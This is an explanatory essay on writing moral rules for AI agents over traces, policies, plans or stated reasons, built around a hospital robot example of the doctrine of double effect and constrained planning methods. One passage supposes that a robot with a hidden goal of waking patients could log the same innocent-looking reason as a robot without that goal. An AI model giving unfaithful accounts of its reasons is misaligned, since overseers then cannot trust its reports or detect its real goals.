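# Moral constraints on an agent's policy, plan or stated reasons

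## What traces, policies, plans and stated reasons contain

Machine ethics is the field of AI research that tries to build moral rules into artificial agents, from household robots to software that plans and acts on someone's behalf. Someone has to write each rule in a form a computer can check and choose what the computer will check it against. One option is to log the agent's behaviour while it runs and look for anything the rule forbids, which suits a rule such as "never enter the operating theatre".

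Other moral rules depend on why a harm happened. Many people see a difference between hurting someone as a means to a goal and hurting someone as a side effect of achieving it, even when the injury is the same. A log of events can be identical in both cases, so researchers have tried defining such rules in terms of the agent's policy (what it would do in every situation), its plan (the actions it has chosen and the goal they serve), or the reasons it gives for acting.

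### Traces and linear temporal logic

A trace is the sequence of states that one run of an agent produces, sometimes with the agent's actions written in between. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. A robot that runs ten times leaves ten traces. A trace rule is a rule that each trace satisfies or violates on its own. In *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013), a trace property is the set of traces that comply with such a rule.

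Researchers usually write trace rules in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced for checking programs. It takes the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not" and adds operators for time. The two that matter most are G, "always", and F, "eventually":

- G ¬awake: at every moment, the ward is not awake.
- F open: at some moment, the door is open.

*Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser game whose spells work only when a temporal formula is true, defines the operators G and F for a finite trace with positions 0 to n−1. G φ holds at position i if φ holds at every position from i to the end. F φ holds at position i if φ holds there or at some later position. Both include the present moment, which is easy to forget when F is read as "eventually". A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0.

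LTL also has X φ, "φ holds at the next position", and φ U ψ, "φ holds until ψ does". The operators can be nested. For example, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) describes a lift that eventually arrives whenever someone presses the call button, which is written G (pressed → F arrived). Pnueli's original logic is for runs that never end, while De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 version, which *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) uses, is for runs that stop, such as a robot's errand.

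Moral rules are fairly easy to write in this notation. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) gave a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot four norms, each an LTL formula with a weight. "Do not injure humans" became, for every x, G (human(x) → ¬injured(x)), with a weight of 40,000. Keeping all the rooms clean had a weight of 1. When the robot cannot obey every norm at once, it may suspend one, but the penalty grows with the norm's weight, so it will leave a great deal of dirt if that avoids an injury. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) proposes a way to infer such formulas from demonstrated behaviour instead of writing them by hand.

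According to *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019), each trace satisfies an LTL property or not "independently of any other trace". Some requirements instead depend on how traces compare with one another. To find out whether a program leaks a secret, for instance, one has to compare runs that start from different secrets. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties.

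### The double-effect principle

The doctrine, or principle, of double effect is the best-known moral rule about why harm came about. Under this rule, causing a harm may be permissible when it is a side effect of pursuing a sufficiently good end, but not when it is the agent's goal or a means to it. A means is an effect the plan needs to reach its goal, while a side effect is one the plan produces but does not need.

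The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided he intends to save his own life and uses no more violence than that requires. The usual modern illustration compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Even if both are equally certain to kill the same number of people, the principle holds that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber might not.

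Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949, which the encyclopedia reproduces, has four conditions:

- the act is good in itself, or at least indifferent;
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not what produces the good one;
- there is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

People often forget the last condition. Foreseeing a harm without intending it is never enough to excuse it, and the encyclopedia's example is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. People also disagree about how strict the principle is. Traditional Catholic versions absolutely prohibit killing an innocent person for the sake of a good end, while a secular version might only require a stronger justification when the harm is a means.

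The doctrine of double effect is awkward to program because it depends on what an agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, stress that the doctrine treats intentions as crucial in themselves, independently of consequences. A program that applies it therefore needs some representation of the agent's intentions. Few people have built one. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and listed three that turn double effect into a working framework.

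### A hospital robot at a shut door

A robot carrying medicine through a hospital at night comes to a shut door beside a ward where patients are sleeping. It sounds its horn. The patients wake and the door opens. This case has three versions, which differ in what led the robot to sound its horn.

- **Version A.** The woken patients call a nurse, and the nurse opens the door.
- **Version B.** The door has a sound sensor and opens when the horn sounds. The patients wake up as well, but their waking does nothing to the door.
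- **Version C.** The world is exactly as in B, but the robot has waking the ward as a goal, in addition to getting the door open.

The harm is waking the ward, and the good is getting the medicine through. Waking the ward is a means in A, a side effect in B and a goal in C. Writers on double effect mostly discuss deaths, which are much more serious than a disturbed night, but the cases have the same structure.

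Stating the versions exactly requires a few definitions from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for actions that lead to a goal. The definitions here come from *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019). A state gives a value to every variable. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the values of variables. An outside, or "exogenous", event also changes values, but it happens by itself when its conditions hold. In the paper's model of the trolley problem, where a bystander can steer a runaway tram away from five people and towards one, pulling the lever is an action and the tram's advance is an outside event.

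The actions and outside events make up the world model, which describes what causes what. A goal is a condition on the final state. A plan consists of a goal and a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the starting state to reach a state where the goal holds.

All three robots have the same one-step plan as far as actions go, namely to sound the horn. The rest looks like this:

| Version | Effects of sounding the horn | Outside event | Goal |
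| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | horn on, ward awake | if the ward is awake, the door opens (nurse) | door open |
| B | horn on, ward awake | if the horn is on, the door opens (sensor) | door open |
| C | horn on, ward awake | if the horn is on, the door opens (sensor) | door open and ward awake |

None of the entries makes waking the ward bad. Lindner and colleagues add that judgment separately, through a function in which the model's builder gives every action and fact a number, negative for morally bad and positive for morally good.

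### The trace is the same in all three versions

Lindner and colleagues compute each step in a fixed order. The agent's action takes effect, then every outside event whose conditions now hold takes effect, and the result is the next state. In version A the horn sounds and the ward wakes, so the condition for the nurse holds and the door opens. In B and C the horn sounds and the ward wakes, so the condition for the sensor holds and the door opens. Over the variables horn, ward and door, each version yields this trace:

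| Position | Horn | Ward | Door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | off | asleep | shut |
| 1 | on | awake | open |

No LTL formula over these variables can separate the versions. G ¬awake is false in all of them because the ward is awake at position 1, and F open is true in all of them. A formula about order, such as ¬awake U open ("the ward stays asleep until the door opens"), doesn't single out version A either. It is true in all three because the ward is asleep at position 0 and the door is open at position 1.

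At each position, a formula consisting of a single fact, such as "open", has the same truth value in A, B and C, because the states are identical. Applying "not" or "and" preserves this, since the result depends only on the truth values of the parts. X and U preserve it too, since they depend only on the truth values of the parts at the present and later positions. Every LTL formula is built from single facts in finitely many of these steps, so every formula has the same truth value in all three versions. Adding the actions to the trace makes no difference, because the action is "sound the horn" each time.

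The same result holds for whole systems and not just single runs. Katoen (2019), in *Branching Time Versus Linear Time*, a lecture from a course on automated verification, states it as an equivalence: two systems produce the same set of traces if and only if they satisfy the same LTL formulas. (His traces are infinite, so to apply this one lets the last state of the robot's trace repeat for ever.)

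The claim depends partly on the phrase "over these variables". Adding a variable for "nurse at the door" would make the traces of A and B differ. Recording events more often might also distinguish them, if the sensor opens the door before anyone has woken up, although a slow sensor would reproduce the order of events in A. Neither change would distinguish B from C, because the ward, the door and the horn behave identically in both and only the robot's goal differs.

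### What the policy adds

A policy is a function that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Kasenberg and Scheutz define it for a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting under uncertainty. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) that the agent takes an available action a in state s, and the probabilities for each state add up to 1. The policy is deterministic if one action in each state has probability 1. More general policies may also depend on how the agent reached its current state.

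Three variables with two values each give eight possible states. The hospital trace passes through two of them, while the policy has an entry for all eight. In the state (off, asleep, open), the ward is asleep and the door is already open. A robot whose only goal is an open door has no use for the horn there, so its policy is probably to drive on quietly. The robot in version C still has an unmet goal there, so it sounds the horn if its policy serves its goals.

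The policy also contains probabilities that a single trace cannot show. Suppose a robot at the shut door sounds its horn nine times in ten and otherwise waits for someone to come past. The trace from one night records only which of the two it did.

A policy lists what the robot does in each state. The world model, rather than the policy, describes what those actions lead to, so the robots in A and B could have the same policy in all eight states.

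### What the plan adds

The plan adds the goal and, together with the world model, the route by which the action reaches it. In version A, the route runs from the horn to the patients, then to the nurse, then to the door. In version B, it runs from the horn to the sensor to the door, bypassing the patients. Version C has the same route to the door as B, but its goal includes a second item.

Given a goal and a plan for reaching it, one can compute whether an effect is a means or a side effect. Roughly, Lindner and colleagues remove the effect from the plan and check whether the goal is still reached, in which case the effect is a side effect.

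A plan covers far fewer states than a policy. It lists the actions to take from one starting state, so the plan "sound the horn" doesn't specify what the robot would do at an open door.

### What stated reasons add

Stated reasons are what an agent says or writes about why it acts. They include an explanation given afterwards to someone who asks, a line in a log file, and the reasoning a language model writes before it answers or acts. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that a robot will need norms to justify its choices in natural language, among other things, because an agent responding to blame has to refer to the norm it was following.

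Stated reasons add the agent's own account of its action. The robot in version A might log "sounded horn so that the patients would call a nurse", and the robot in version B "sounded horn to trigger the door sensor". These lines describe what the action was for and how it was meant to work, in words that a nurse or a hospital manager can read without access to the planner. The agent produces them as a further output alongside the action, and they may or may not be faithful, meaning that they match what actually determined the action. The robot in version C could log exactly the same line as the robot in version B.

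## Choosing which of them a moral rule should constrain

A trace is usually the cheapest thing to check, because the robot's ordinary log supplies it. Checking the policy, the plan or the stated reasons takes something more from the agent or from whoever built it. It therefore makes sense to start with a trace rule and go further only if it fails:

1. Take two cases that the rule must judge differently and work out whether they can produce the same trace.
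2. If they can, look for a variable to add to the trace that tells them apart.
3. If no variable does, consider forbidding the harm outright, whatever its cause.
4. If that forbids too much, write the rule over the policy, the plan or the reasons.

### Looking for a shared trace

An agent that acts partly by chance can produce several traces in the same case. If even one trace *t* can occur both in a case that the rule should permit and in a case that it should forbid, a trace rule gets one of the two cases wrong, because it gives *t* a single verdict. If no trace is shared between the two kinds of case, and there are finitely many traces, each of finite length, some LTL formula will separate them, although in the worst case it lists the forbidden traces one by one.

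Many moral rules pass this test. A robot that knocks before entering a patient's room leaves a different trace from one that barges in, if the log includes knocking. The rule "don't wake patients in order to get something" fails because versions A, B and C of the hospital case all have the same trace. The rule should permit B, where waking the ward is a side effect, and forbid A, where it is a means, and C, where it is a goal.

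### Adding variables to the trace

A "nurse called" variable would distinguish version A from version B. The formula G (horn → ¬called), "whenever the horn is on, the patients have not called a nurse", is false in A and true in B. But the variable is only a proxy for what the rule is about. If the patients in B called a nurse to complain, the formula would be false there too, even though the sensor had already opened the door.

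A variable for "this door has a sensor" works better, and the hospital can set it from the building plans. The rule G (horn → sensor) lets the robot use its horn only at doors that respond to sound. This forbids A and permits B without anyone monitoring the patients.

However, both variables record facts about the hospital, not what the robot was counting on. A robot might sound its horn because it wrongly believes the door has a sensor. The door doesn't respond, but the patients wake up and call a nurse, who opens it. The resulting trace is the same as in A, even though the robot's plan was the one in B.

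B and C differ only in the robot's goal, so no camera or microphone can tell them apart. One could add the goal to the trace as another variable, but then someone would have to read it out of the robot, and the rule would in effect be a constraint on goals.

### Forbidding the harm outright

The formula G ¬awake forbids waking the ward for any reason. It stops the robots in A and C, but also the robot in B, which has to wait at a door it could have opened. Whether that matters depends on how often version B comes up and what is at stake when it does. A hospital would probably accept a flat ban on robots cutting power to a ventilator, but a flat ban on noise is harder to defend if someone down the corridor needs the medicine.

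Weighted norms, like those Kasenberg and Scheutz gave their vacuum-cleaning robot, are less strict than the ban because they would let the delivery robot wake the ward when the delivery matters enough. But a single weight on waking the ward applies equally to A, B and C, so a delivery important enough to justify the harm as a side effect would also justify it as a means. A secular version of double effect needs a heavier weight for harm as a means than for harm as a side effect, so the robot's designer again needs a way to tell which weight applies.

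### Matching the norm to the object

When these repairs fail, the kind of norm determines where to look next.

| Norm | Hospital example | Constrain | What must be available | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on risk | Wake the ward on at most 1% of nights | Policy | The probability of each action in each state, and of what follows from it | The developer supplies the policy; the hospital supplies figures on its doors and patients |
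| Equal treatment | Wait as long outside a public ward as outside a private one | Policy | The policy's choices in pairs of states that differ only in the type of ward | The developer supplies the policy; the hospital decides which differences must not count |
| "Not as a means" | Don't get a door open by waking patients | Plan | The goal, the actions, the world model and a list of harms | The planning program supplies the goal and actions; engineers write the world model; the hospital lists the harms |
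| "Not for that reason" | Don't set out to wake patients | Goals or stated reasons | The agent's goals in readable form, or its own account and evidence that the account is faithful | The programmer supplies the goals, or the agent supplies the account and an independent tester checks it |

A limit on risk should apply to the policy, as an example shows. Suppose the robot meets a shut door on one night in twenty and sounds its horn there nine times in ten, and that the horn always wakes the ward. The chance of waking the ward on a given night is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or 4.5%, well over the 1% limit. To comply, the robot would have to sound its horn at no more than one shut door in five, since 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. On most nights the robot meets no shut door, so its log looks the same whether or not its policy keeps to the limit.

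Equal treatment depends on how the robot acts in comparable cases, so a single log can't establish it. A ten-minute wait outside a public ward is fine if the robot would also have waited ten minutes outside a private one. Someone could compare logs from hundreds of nights, but only the policy specifies what the robot would do in states it hasn't visited yet.

Research by Joshua Knobe counts against using human labels in place of a world model to decide whether a harm is a means or a side effect, as "not as a means" requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that people are more likely to say that someone brought a result about intentionally when they disapprove of it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many people might say that he intended the workman's death, but not say so if he had diverted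 the trolley to save five people. A labeller who works like this has already made the moral judgment that the label was supposed to inform. Computing the label from a plan avoids this, but it is still hard to separate a harm from a means that all but consists of it, which is known as the "problem of closeness".

### The objection that intentions don't settle permissibility

Plans and goals take more work to check than traces, and many philosophers would say that checking them is misplaced, because an agent's intentions don't settle whether its act is permissible. McMahan (2009) defends the relevance of intention in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, but thinks critics of this view have probably made double effect a minority position in moral philosophy.

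Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the objection, which McMahan quotes, concerns a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. We don't know whether he is a tactical bomber or a terror bomber who wants the explosion to kill the children. If double effect is correct, we apparently have to tell him that it depends on his intentions. Thomson finds it absurd that he should decide whether he may drop the bombs by "looking inward for the intention with ...". In her view, facts about the world outside his head settle the question. She also imagines Alfred, who wants his wife dead and buys what he believes is poison but is really the only cure for her illness. She says that surely he may give it to her.

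T. M. Scanlon, in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), tries to explain why intention seems to matter when it doesn't. In one of his cases, five patients need organs and a sixth will die without a drug that the hospital has in stock. Everyone he discussed it with agreed that the doctors may not withhold the drug to make the sixth patient's organs available. Yet they may withhold it if the other five need the same drug and there isn't enough for everyone. The doctrine of double effect explains this difference by the doctors' intentions, but Scanlon explains it by the exceptions to the duty to give aid. Other patients' need for the drug is a good reason to make an exception, while the usefulness of someone's death is not. A doctor who withholds the drug to obtain the organs therefore acts wrongly because he has broken the duty.

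Scanlon treats the bombers the same way. The rules of war allow deadly force only for a military objective, and only with precautions and proportionate civilian losses. Civilians are not a military objective even when killing them would shorten the war, so terror bombing has no justification, whatever the pilot intends.

His later book, *Moral Dimensions* (2008), separates two questions, as Lillehammer explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010). The "deliberative" question is whether an agent may do something. The "critical" question is whether the agent took the right considerations into account in deciding to do it. If I break a promise for selfish reasons, my act is wrong because of the promise, and my selfishness is a fault in how I made the decision. An agent can also do what morality demands for the wrong reasons. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn't*, a review of the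 book, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity.

In the hospital, this objection is strongest against distinguishing B from C. If delivering the medicine justifies the noise in B, it also justifies the noise in C, and the second robot's wish to wake people is a defect in the robot, not in what it did. In A, however, the benefit comes from disturbing the patients, and Scanlon suggests that the benefit others get from harming someone generally can't justify the harm. He is thinking of death and injury, so this may not apply to lost sleep. If it does, a designer who agrees with him still has to distinguish A from B, and can do so from the world model without knowing the robot's intentions.

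### Replies to Thomson and Scanlon

McMahan replies that nobody has to introspect to decide what is permissible. Someone who wants to act permissibly usually hasn't formed an intention yet, because what they intend will depend on what they decide is permissible. The terror bomber has formed one, and can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs with that intention. McMahan answers that he may not. Likewise, Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but not with the intention of killing her. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, also thinks the critics have misunderstood how intention enters the doctrine. He restates the doctrine using the distinction between a type of act and a token, which is one particular performance of that type.

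This seems even less absurd for a planning program. It can pass a candidate plan to a separate checker before acting, so it doesn't need to introspect.

Scanlon also argues that permissibility applies only to options an agent can choose between, and that we can't choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer objects that this may prove too much, because we also choose means by judging that there is sufficient reason for them. If we can't choose our reasons, it's unclear how we can choose our means, and then no act done as a means could be impermissible. McMahan gives the counterexample of someone who could save a stranger with a trivial sacrifice but doesn't see the stranger's need as a reason. If he can't choose to see it as one, he can't choose to act on it, and it seems to follow that he does nothing wrong by letting the stranger die. Even if Scanlon's argument holds for people, it doesn't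 help much against a rule on a program's goals, because a programmer who writes them down does choose them.

Some acts seem wrong because of the intention behind them. In Lillehammer's example, someone tells your friends an embarrassing truth about you purely to humiliate you. He thinks that identifying the act as a humiliation is enough to explain what is wrong with it, and that looking for a more basic principle adds nothing.

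The hardest case for double effect is probably Thomson's loop, a version of the trolley problem in which the track with one person on it curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if it didn't hit the one. Hitting him is now a means of saving them. Thomson and Scanlon think it remains permissible to turn the trolley. McMahan has never shared that intuition. He asks us to suppose that, after diverting the trolley, the bystander finds that she can free the man in time. He thinks she must free him, even though the five will then die, and if so, it's hard to see how she could have been allowed to send the trolley towards him. I doubt readers who start with Thomson's intuition will all give it up, but the example makes the man's role as a means much more vivid.

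Markoč rejects double effect and concludes in his doctoral thesis that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility, but he finds the arguments from oddness flawed, along with the argument that we can't choose our intentions. He thinks the best evidence that intentions are irrelevant is that every attempt to justify their relevance has failed.

### What intending a means does to later reasoning

In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) treats the same distinction as a matter of psychology. He argues that intentions are typically parts of plans, which people use to coordinate what they do over time. In his account, an intention has three roles in what the agent goes on to think and do, and a side effect that the agent merely expects has none of them.

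**It prompts further planning.** An agent that intends something has to work out how to bring it about. The robot in version A has to work out how to wake the patients, which might mean moving closer to the beds or using a louder horn. The robot in version B only has to work out how to trigger the sensor.

**It rules out conflicting options.** Bratman holds that a rational person's intentions must be "strongly consistent", meaning that the person could carry them all out if their beliefs were true. He can want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing that there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. The robot in A therefore can't shut the ward's soundproof door before using its horn, because the patients would sleep on, but the robot in B can.

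**It guides effort.** In one of Bratman's examples, he steers a missile towards a target in a video game. He adjusts his aim by watching the target and stops trying when he sees that he has hit it. Similarly, the robot in A monitors the patients and tries again if they don't wake, while the robot in B monitors the door.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a reading of Aquinas on self-defence that fits this last role. On this reading, Aquinas forbids making killing the goal that guides one's efforts, because someone who aims to kill will fight more viciously than self-defence requires.

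None of this shows that intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it. Bratman says in a later book that one can accept the distinction between intending and foreseeing without supposing that it "can bear so much moral weight" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*).

### What follows for a designer

A designer who sides with Scanlon can still use Bratman's account, because Scanlon accepts that intentions have what he calls "predictive significance". In Lillehammer's summary, if I break a promise in order to harm you, my intention gives you grounds to worry about what I'll do next. Someone choosing a robot for a hospital has the same worry. The three robots behaved identically at the shut door, but they come apart elsewhere if they keep their plans and goals:

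| New situation | Robot from A | Robot from B | Robot from C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patients sleep through the first blast | Sounds the horn again | Drives through the open door | Sounds the horn again |
| The ward has a soundproof door that the robot could shut first | Has to leave it open | Is free to shut it | Has to leave it open |
| The corridor door is already open | Drives through quietly | Drives through quietly | Sounds the horn |

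We can predict less about what a robot will do from its means in A than from its goal in C. If the hospital gives the first robot a silent remote control for the door, and the robot makes a fresh plan each time, it may well stop waking people. The robot in C will keep waking them, because that is part of its goal.

This reason for constraining intentions holds whether or not C acted wrongly on the first night. McMahan imagines a commander with two pilots, one well-motivated but incompetent, the other a highly skilled terror bomber. He thinks the commander may send the terror bomber, even though that pilot will act impermissibly, because the mission matters more. That is plausible for a single raid whose results the commander can foresee. But a hospital that buys a robot is choosing its conduct for thousands of nights, most of which nobody has described in advance.

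Patients' expectations might be another ground. Scanlon considers the idea that people put themselves in a hospital's care on the understanding that its staff won't aim to make them worse for someone else's benefit. The basic wrong would then be violating that understanding, and the intention would matter only because it is part of what was understood. He doubts that the understanding has to include intentions, since "staff will treat my illness as well as they can" covers the same cases. A hospital could still promise its patients that no robot will set out to wake them, but to keep that promise it would need some way to check the robots' goals.

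If prediction is the only reason for caring about intentions, however, checking the policy may be simpler. A tester can find out whether a robot sounds its horn at an open door by looking up what its policy does in that state, without knowing its goals. This works for every situation the tester thinks to include. A constraint on goals is more useful for situations nobody thought of, provided the agent has goals stable enough to predict what it will do there. A programmer can read the goals directly from a hand-written planner, but someone has to test for them in a trained agent.

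## Writing the rule over the policy

It is easy to look up what a policy does in one state, but a moral rule usually has to judge the whole policy, including how often it leads to harm. The agent also has a job to do. To represent that job, we can add to the Markov decision process a reward, which is a number the agent earns at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π in a state *s*, written V^π(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in *s* and follows π.

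### Moral principles as functions of policies

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, argue against trying to make an agent moral by building penalties into its reward. Their reasons are that small changes to a reward can cause large changes in behaviour, and that combining the task and morality in a single number sets an exchange rate between them that perhaps nobody intended.

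They keep the two apart. In their formulation, a moral principle ρ is a function that takes a whole policy and returns "moral" or "immoral". It relies on an "ethical context", which holds whatever information the verdict needs, such as a list of forbidden states. The agent's problem is then:

maximise V^π over all policies π for which ρ(π) is true.

The price of morality, ψ, is the largest loss in value that this restriction causes in any state, comparing the best moral policy with the best policy of any kind. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, use the largest loss because an average could hide a heavy loss in a few states. ψ covers only the task's reward, so in the hospital it includes the slower deliveries but not the sleep that the patients gain.

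Sometimes no policy satisfies the principle. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and ask the developer to reconsider the task or the ethical context. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, contrast this with their own planner, which always returns the least objectionable policy. Before a robot is deployed, it may be more useful to learn that no acceptable policy exists, because the hospital can still change the route. A robot already in the corridor has to do something, so a planner that always returns a policy may suit it better.

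### Occupancy measures and the linear program

A robot with two actions in each of eight states has 2⁸ = 256 deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones, so testing them one at a time is impractical. Svegliato and colleagues instead search them all at once with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a sum subject to linear conditions.

The unknowns in the program are the occupancy measures μ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. If a robot is certain to sound its horn at a shut door only at steps 0 and 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then μ(shut door, horn) = 1 + 0.9² = 1.81.

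The program maximises the sum of μ(s, a) times the expected reward for taking *a* in *s*. No μ(s, a) may be negative, and for every state s′:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a)

Here d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* leads from s to s′. The equation sets the visits to each state equal to the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. Without it, the solution could include visits to a rewarding state that the robot cannot reach.

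Dividing μ(s, a) by the total for all actions in *s* gives the probability of taking *a* in *s*, which recovers the policy. A moral principle adds another condition on μ.

### A rule that allows one waking in ten

Suppose the robot meets one shut door and chooses once, and then the run ends. Sounding the horn earns 3 and always wakes the ward. Waiting for someone to come past earns 2. The rule caps the expected number of wakings at 0.1.

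With only one choice to make, the occupancy measures are simply the probabilities of the two actions. The program is:

- maximise 3μ(horn) + 2μ(wait),
- with μ(horn) + μ(wait) = 1,
- and μ(horn) ≤ 0.1.

Sounding the horn with higher probability raises the value, so the best policy sounds it with the highest probability the rule allows, 0.1. Its value is 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.1. Without the rule, the robot would always sound its horn and earn 3, so the price of morality is 0.9. A flat ban on waking the ward would reduce the value to 2, a loss of 1.

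As with the 1% limit on wakings, no single trace satisfies or violates this rule. Each trace contains one waking or none, so applying the limit of 0.1 to each trace separately would turn it back into the flat ban.

A penalty in the reward can't reproduce the rule either. With a penalty of *p* for waking the ward, using the horn gives a reward of 3 − *p*. The robot always uses the horn if *p* is below 1 and never uses it if *p* is above 1. If *p* is exactly 1, every policy is equally good, including the one that wakes the ward every time.

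Some people will object, however, that the compliant policy is randomised. Kolker and colleagues leave randomised policies out of their planner, partly because "arguably, randomness is not acceptable in ethical decision making". A patient who asks why the robot woke her tonight but waited quietly last night would have to be told that there was no reason. If the hospital insists on a deterministic policy, the robot must always wait, and the loss rises to 1.

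The hospital can't rely on rounding to produce a deterministic policy that stays within the limit. Svegliato and colleagues describe getting one by choosing the most probable action in each state. Here that gives "always wait", which is safe. But if the limit were 0.6, the program would use the horn with probability 0.6, and after rounding the robot would wake the ward every time.

### Three example principles

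Svegliato and colleagues work out three moral principles and name each after an ethical theory, while acknowledging that the versions are simplified.

- **Divine command theory.** The ethical context is a set of forbidden states. A policy is moral if, in every state, the action it chooses has no chance of leading to a forbidden one: T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state *s* and forbidden state *f*.
- **Prima facie duties.** This theory holds that moral duties can conflict with one another. Neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and a policy is moral if the total penalty it can expect from the start stays within a tolerance τ. The horn rule has this form, with one duty (let the ward sleep), a penalty of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1.
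- **Virtue ethics.** The ethical context is a set of trajectories by a moral exemplar. A policy is moral if its action in every state is one that the exemplar took in that state.

Only the duties principle depends on probabilities. One could check the other two on the agent's actual runs, trace by trace, by seeing whether each step enters a forbidden state, for one principle, or matches the exemplar, for the other. Unlike a trace rule, both also cover states the agent never reaches.

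### What the linear program leaves out

The program writes the forbidden-state principle in terms of occupancy measures, as T(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0 for every state *s*, action *a* and forbidden state *f*. This condition no longer constrains what the policy would do in states it never visits, because μ(s, a) is 0 for those states.

Suppose the hospital forbids every state in which the ward is awake, and the robot never leaves the corridor. Under its policy, it would sound the horn if it were inside the ward. The original principle rejects this policy, but the occupancy version accepts it. The program's solution doesn't specify an action for the robot inside the ward, because calculating one would mean dividing 0 by 0.

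Svegliato and colleagues state as a theorem that any moral principle can be written as a constraint on occupancy measures. Their proof sketch replaces the policy with a ratio of occupancy measures, which fails in states the policy never visits. This matters if the robot ends up in such a state anyway, either because a porter wheels it into the ward or because the model wrongly treats the state as unreachable.

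A developer can close this gap by giving every state a small chance of being the starting state, so that no total is 0. This works for forbidden states, but it changes the rule for duties, because the expected penalty becomes an average over all those starting states. A simpler method is to delete every action that could lead to a forbidden state before running the program, but then one state with no safe action makes the whole system unrealizable, even if the robot would never have gone there.

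For the virtue principle, the weaker version is probably the one a developer wants. The original demands an example for every state, and a few demonstrations won't cover them all. The occupancy version sets μ(s, a) ≤ 1 where the action matches an example and μ(s, a) ≤ 0 where it doesn't. (Taken literally, the 1 also limits how often the robot may repeat an approved action, so a developer would need a larger number there.)

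Discounting causes another mismatch. Svegliato and colleagues define the penalty for neglected duties without a discount, but occupancy measures are discounted. With γ at 0.9, a waking ten steps from now counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of a waking, so a policy could meet the limit by delaying the harm.

### Driving simulations and a user study

Svegliato and colleagues tested the three principles on a simulated car crossing a small city. On each road the car finds light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then drives 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it.

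The forbidden states were "hazardous" ones (driving above the speed limit) and, in a stricter setting, also "inconsiderate" ones (driving at the limit in heavy traffic). The two duties were to drive smoothly and to drive carefully. The exemplar drove cautiously and, in the stricter setting, also avoided highways and crowded places such as the school. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy.

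| Principle | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden states | Hazardous | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | Hazardous and inconsiderate | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplar | Cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
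| Exemplar | Cautious, avoiding highways and crowds | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

How much a moral constraint reduces the car's performance depends much more on the setting than on the theory. The stricter forbidden-state rule and the cautious exemplar reduce it by exactly the same amount on every task, presumably because both lead the car to drive at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. Avoiding highways and crowds reduces performance slightly on the third task and enormously on the second. With a tolerance of 9, the car randomises its speed on its first road and sometimes drives above the limit in light traffic, just as the hospital robot randomises its use of the horn.

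They also ran a user study with seven planning and robotics experts, who knew Markov decision processes but not ethics. Each expert had to make the car obey a set of requirements, once by changing the reward and once by filling in the ethical context for the duties principle. The car could never speed in heavy traffic. It could speed in light traffic, or drive at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once in expectation.

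With the duties principle, every expert's policy was optimal and met the requirements, whereas most policies developed with the reward either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow. Development took a mean of 24 minutes with the duties principle and 45 with the reward.

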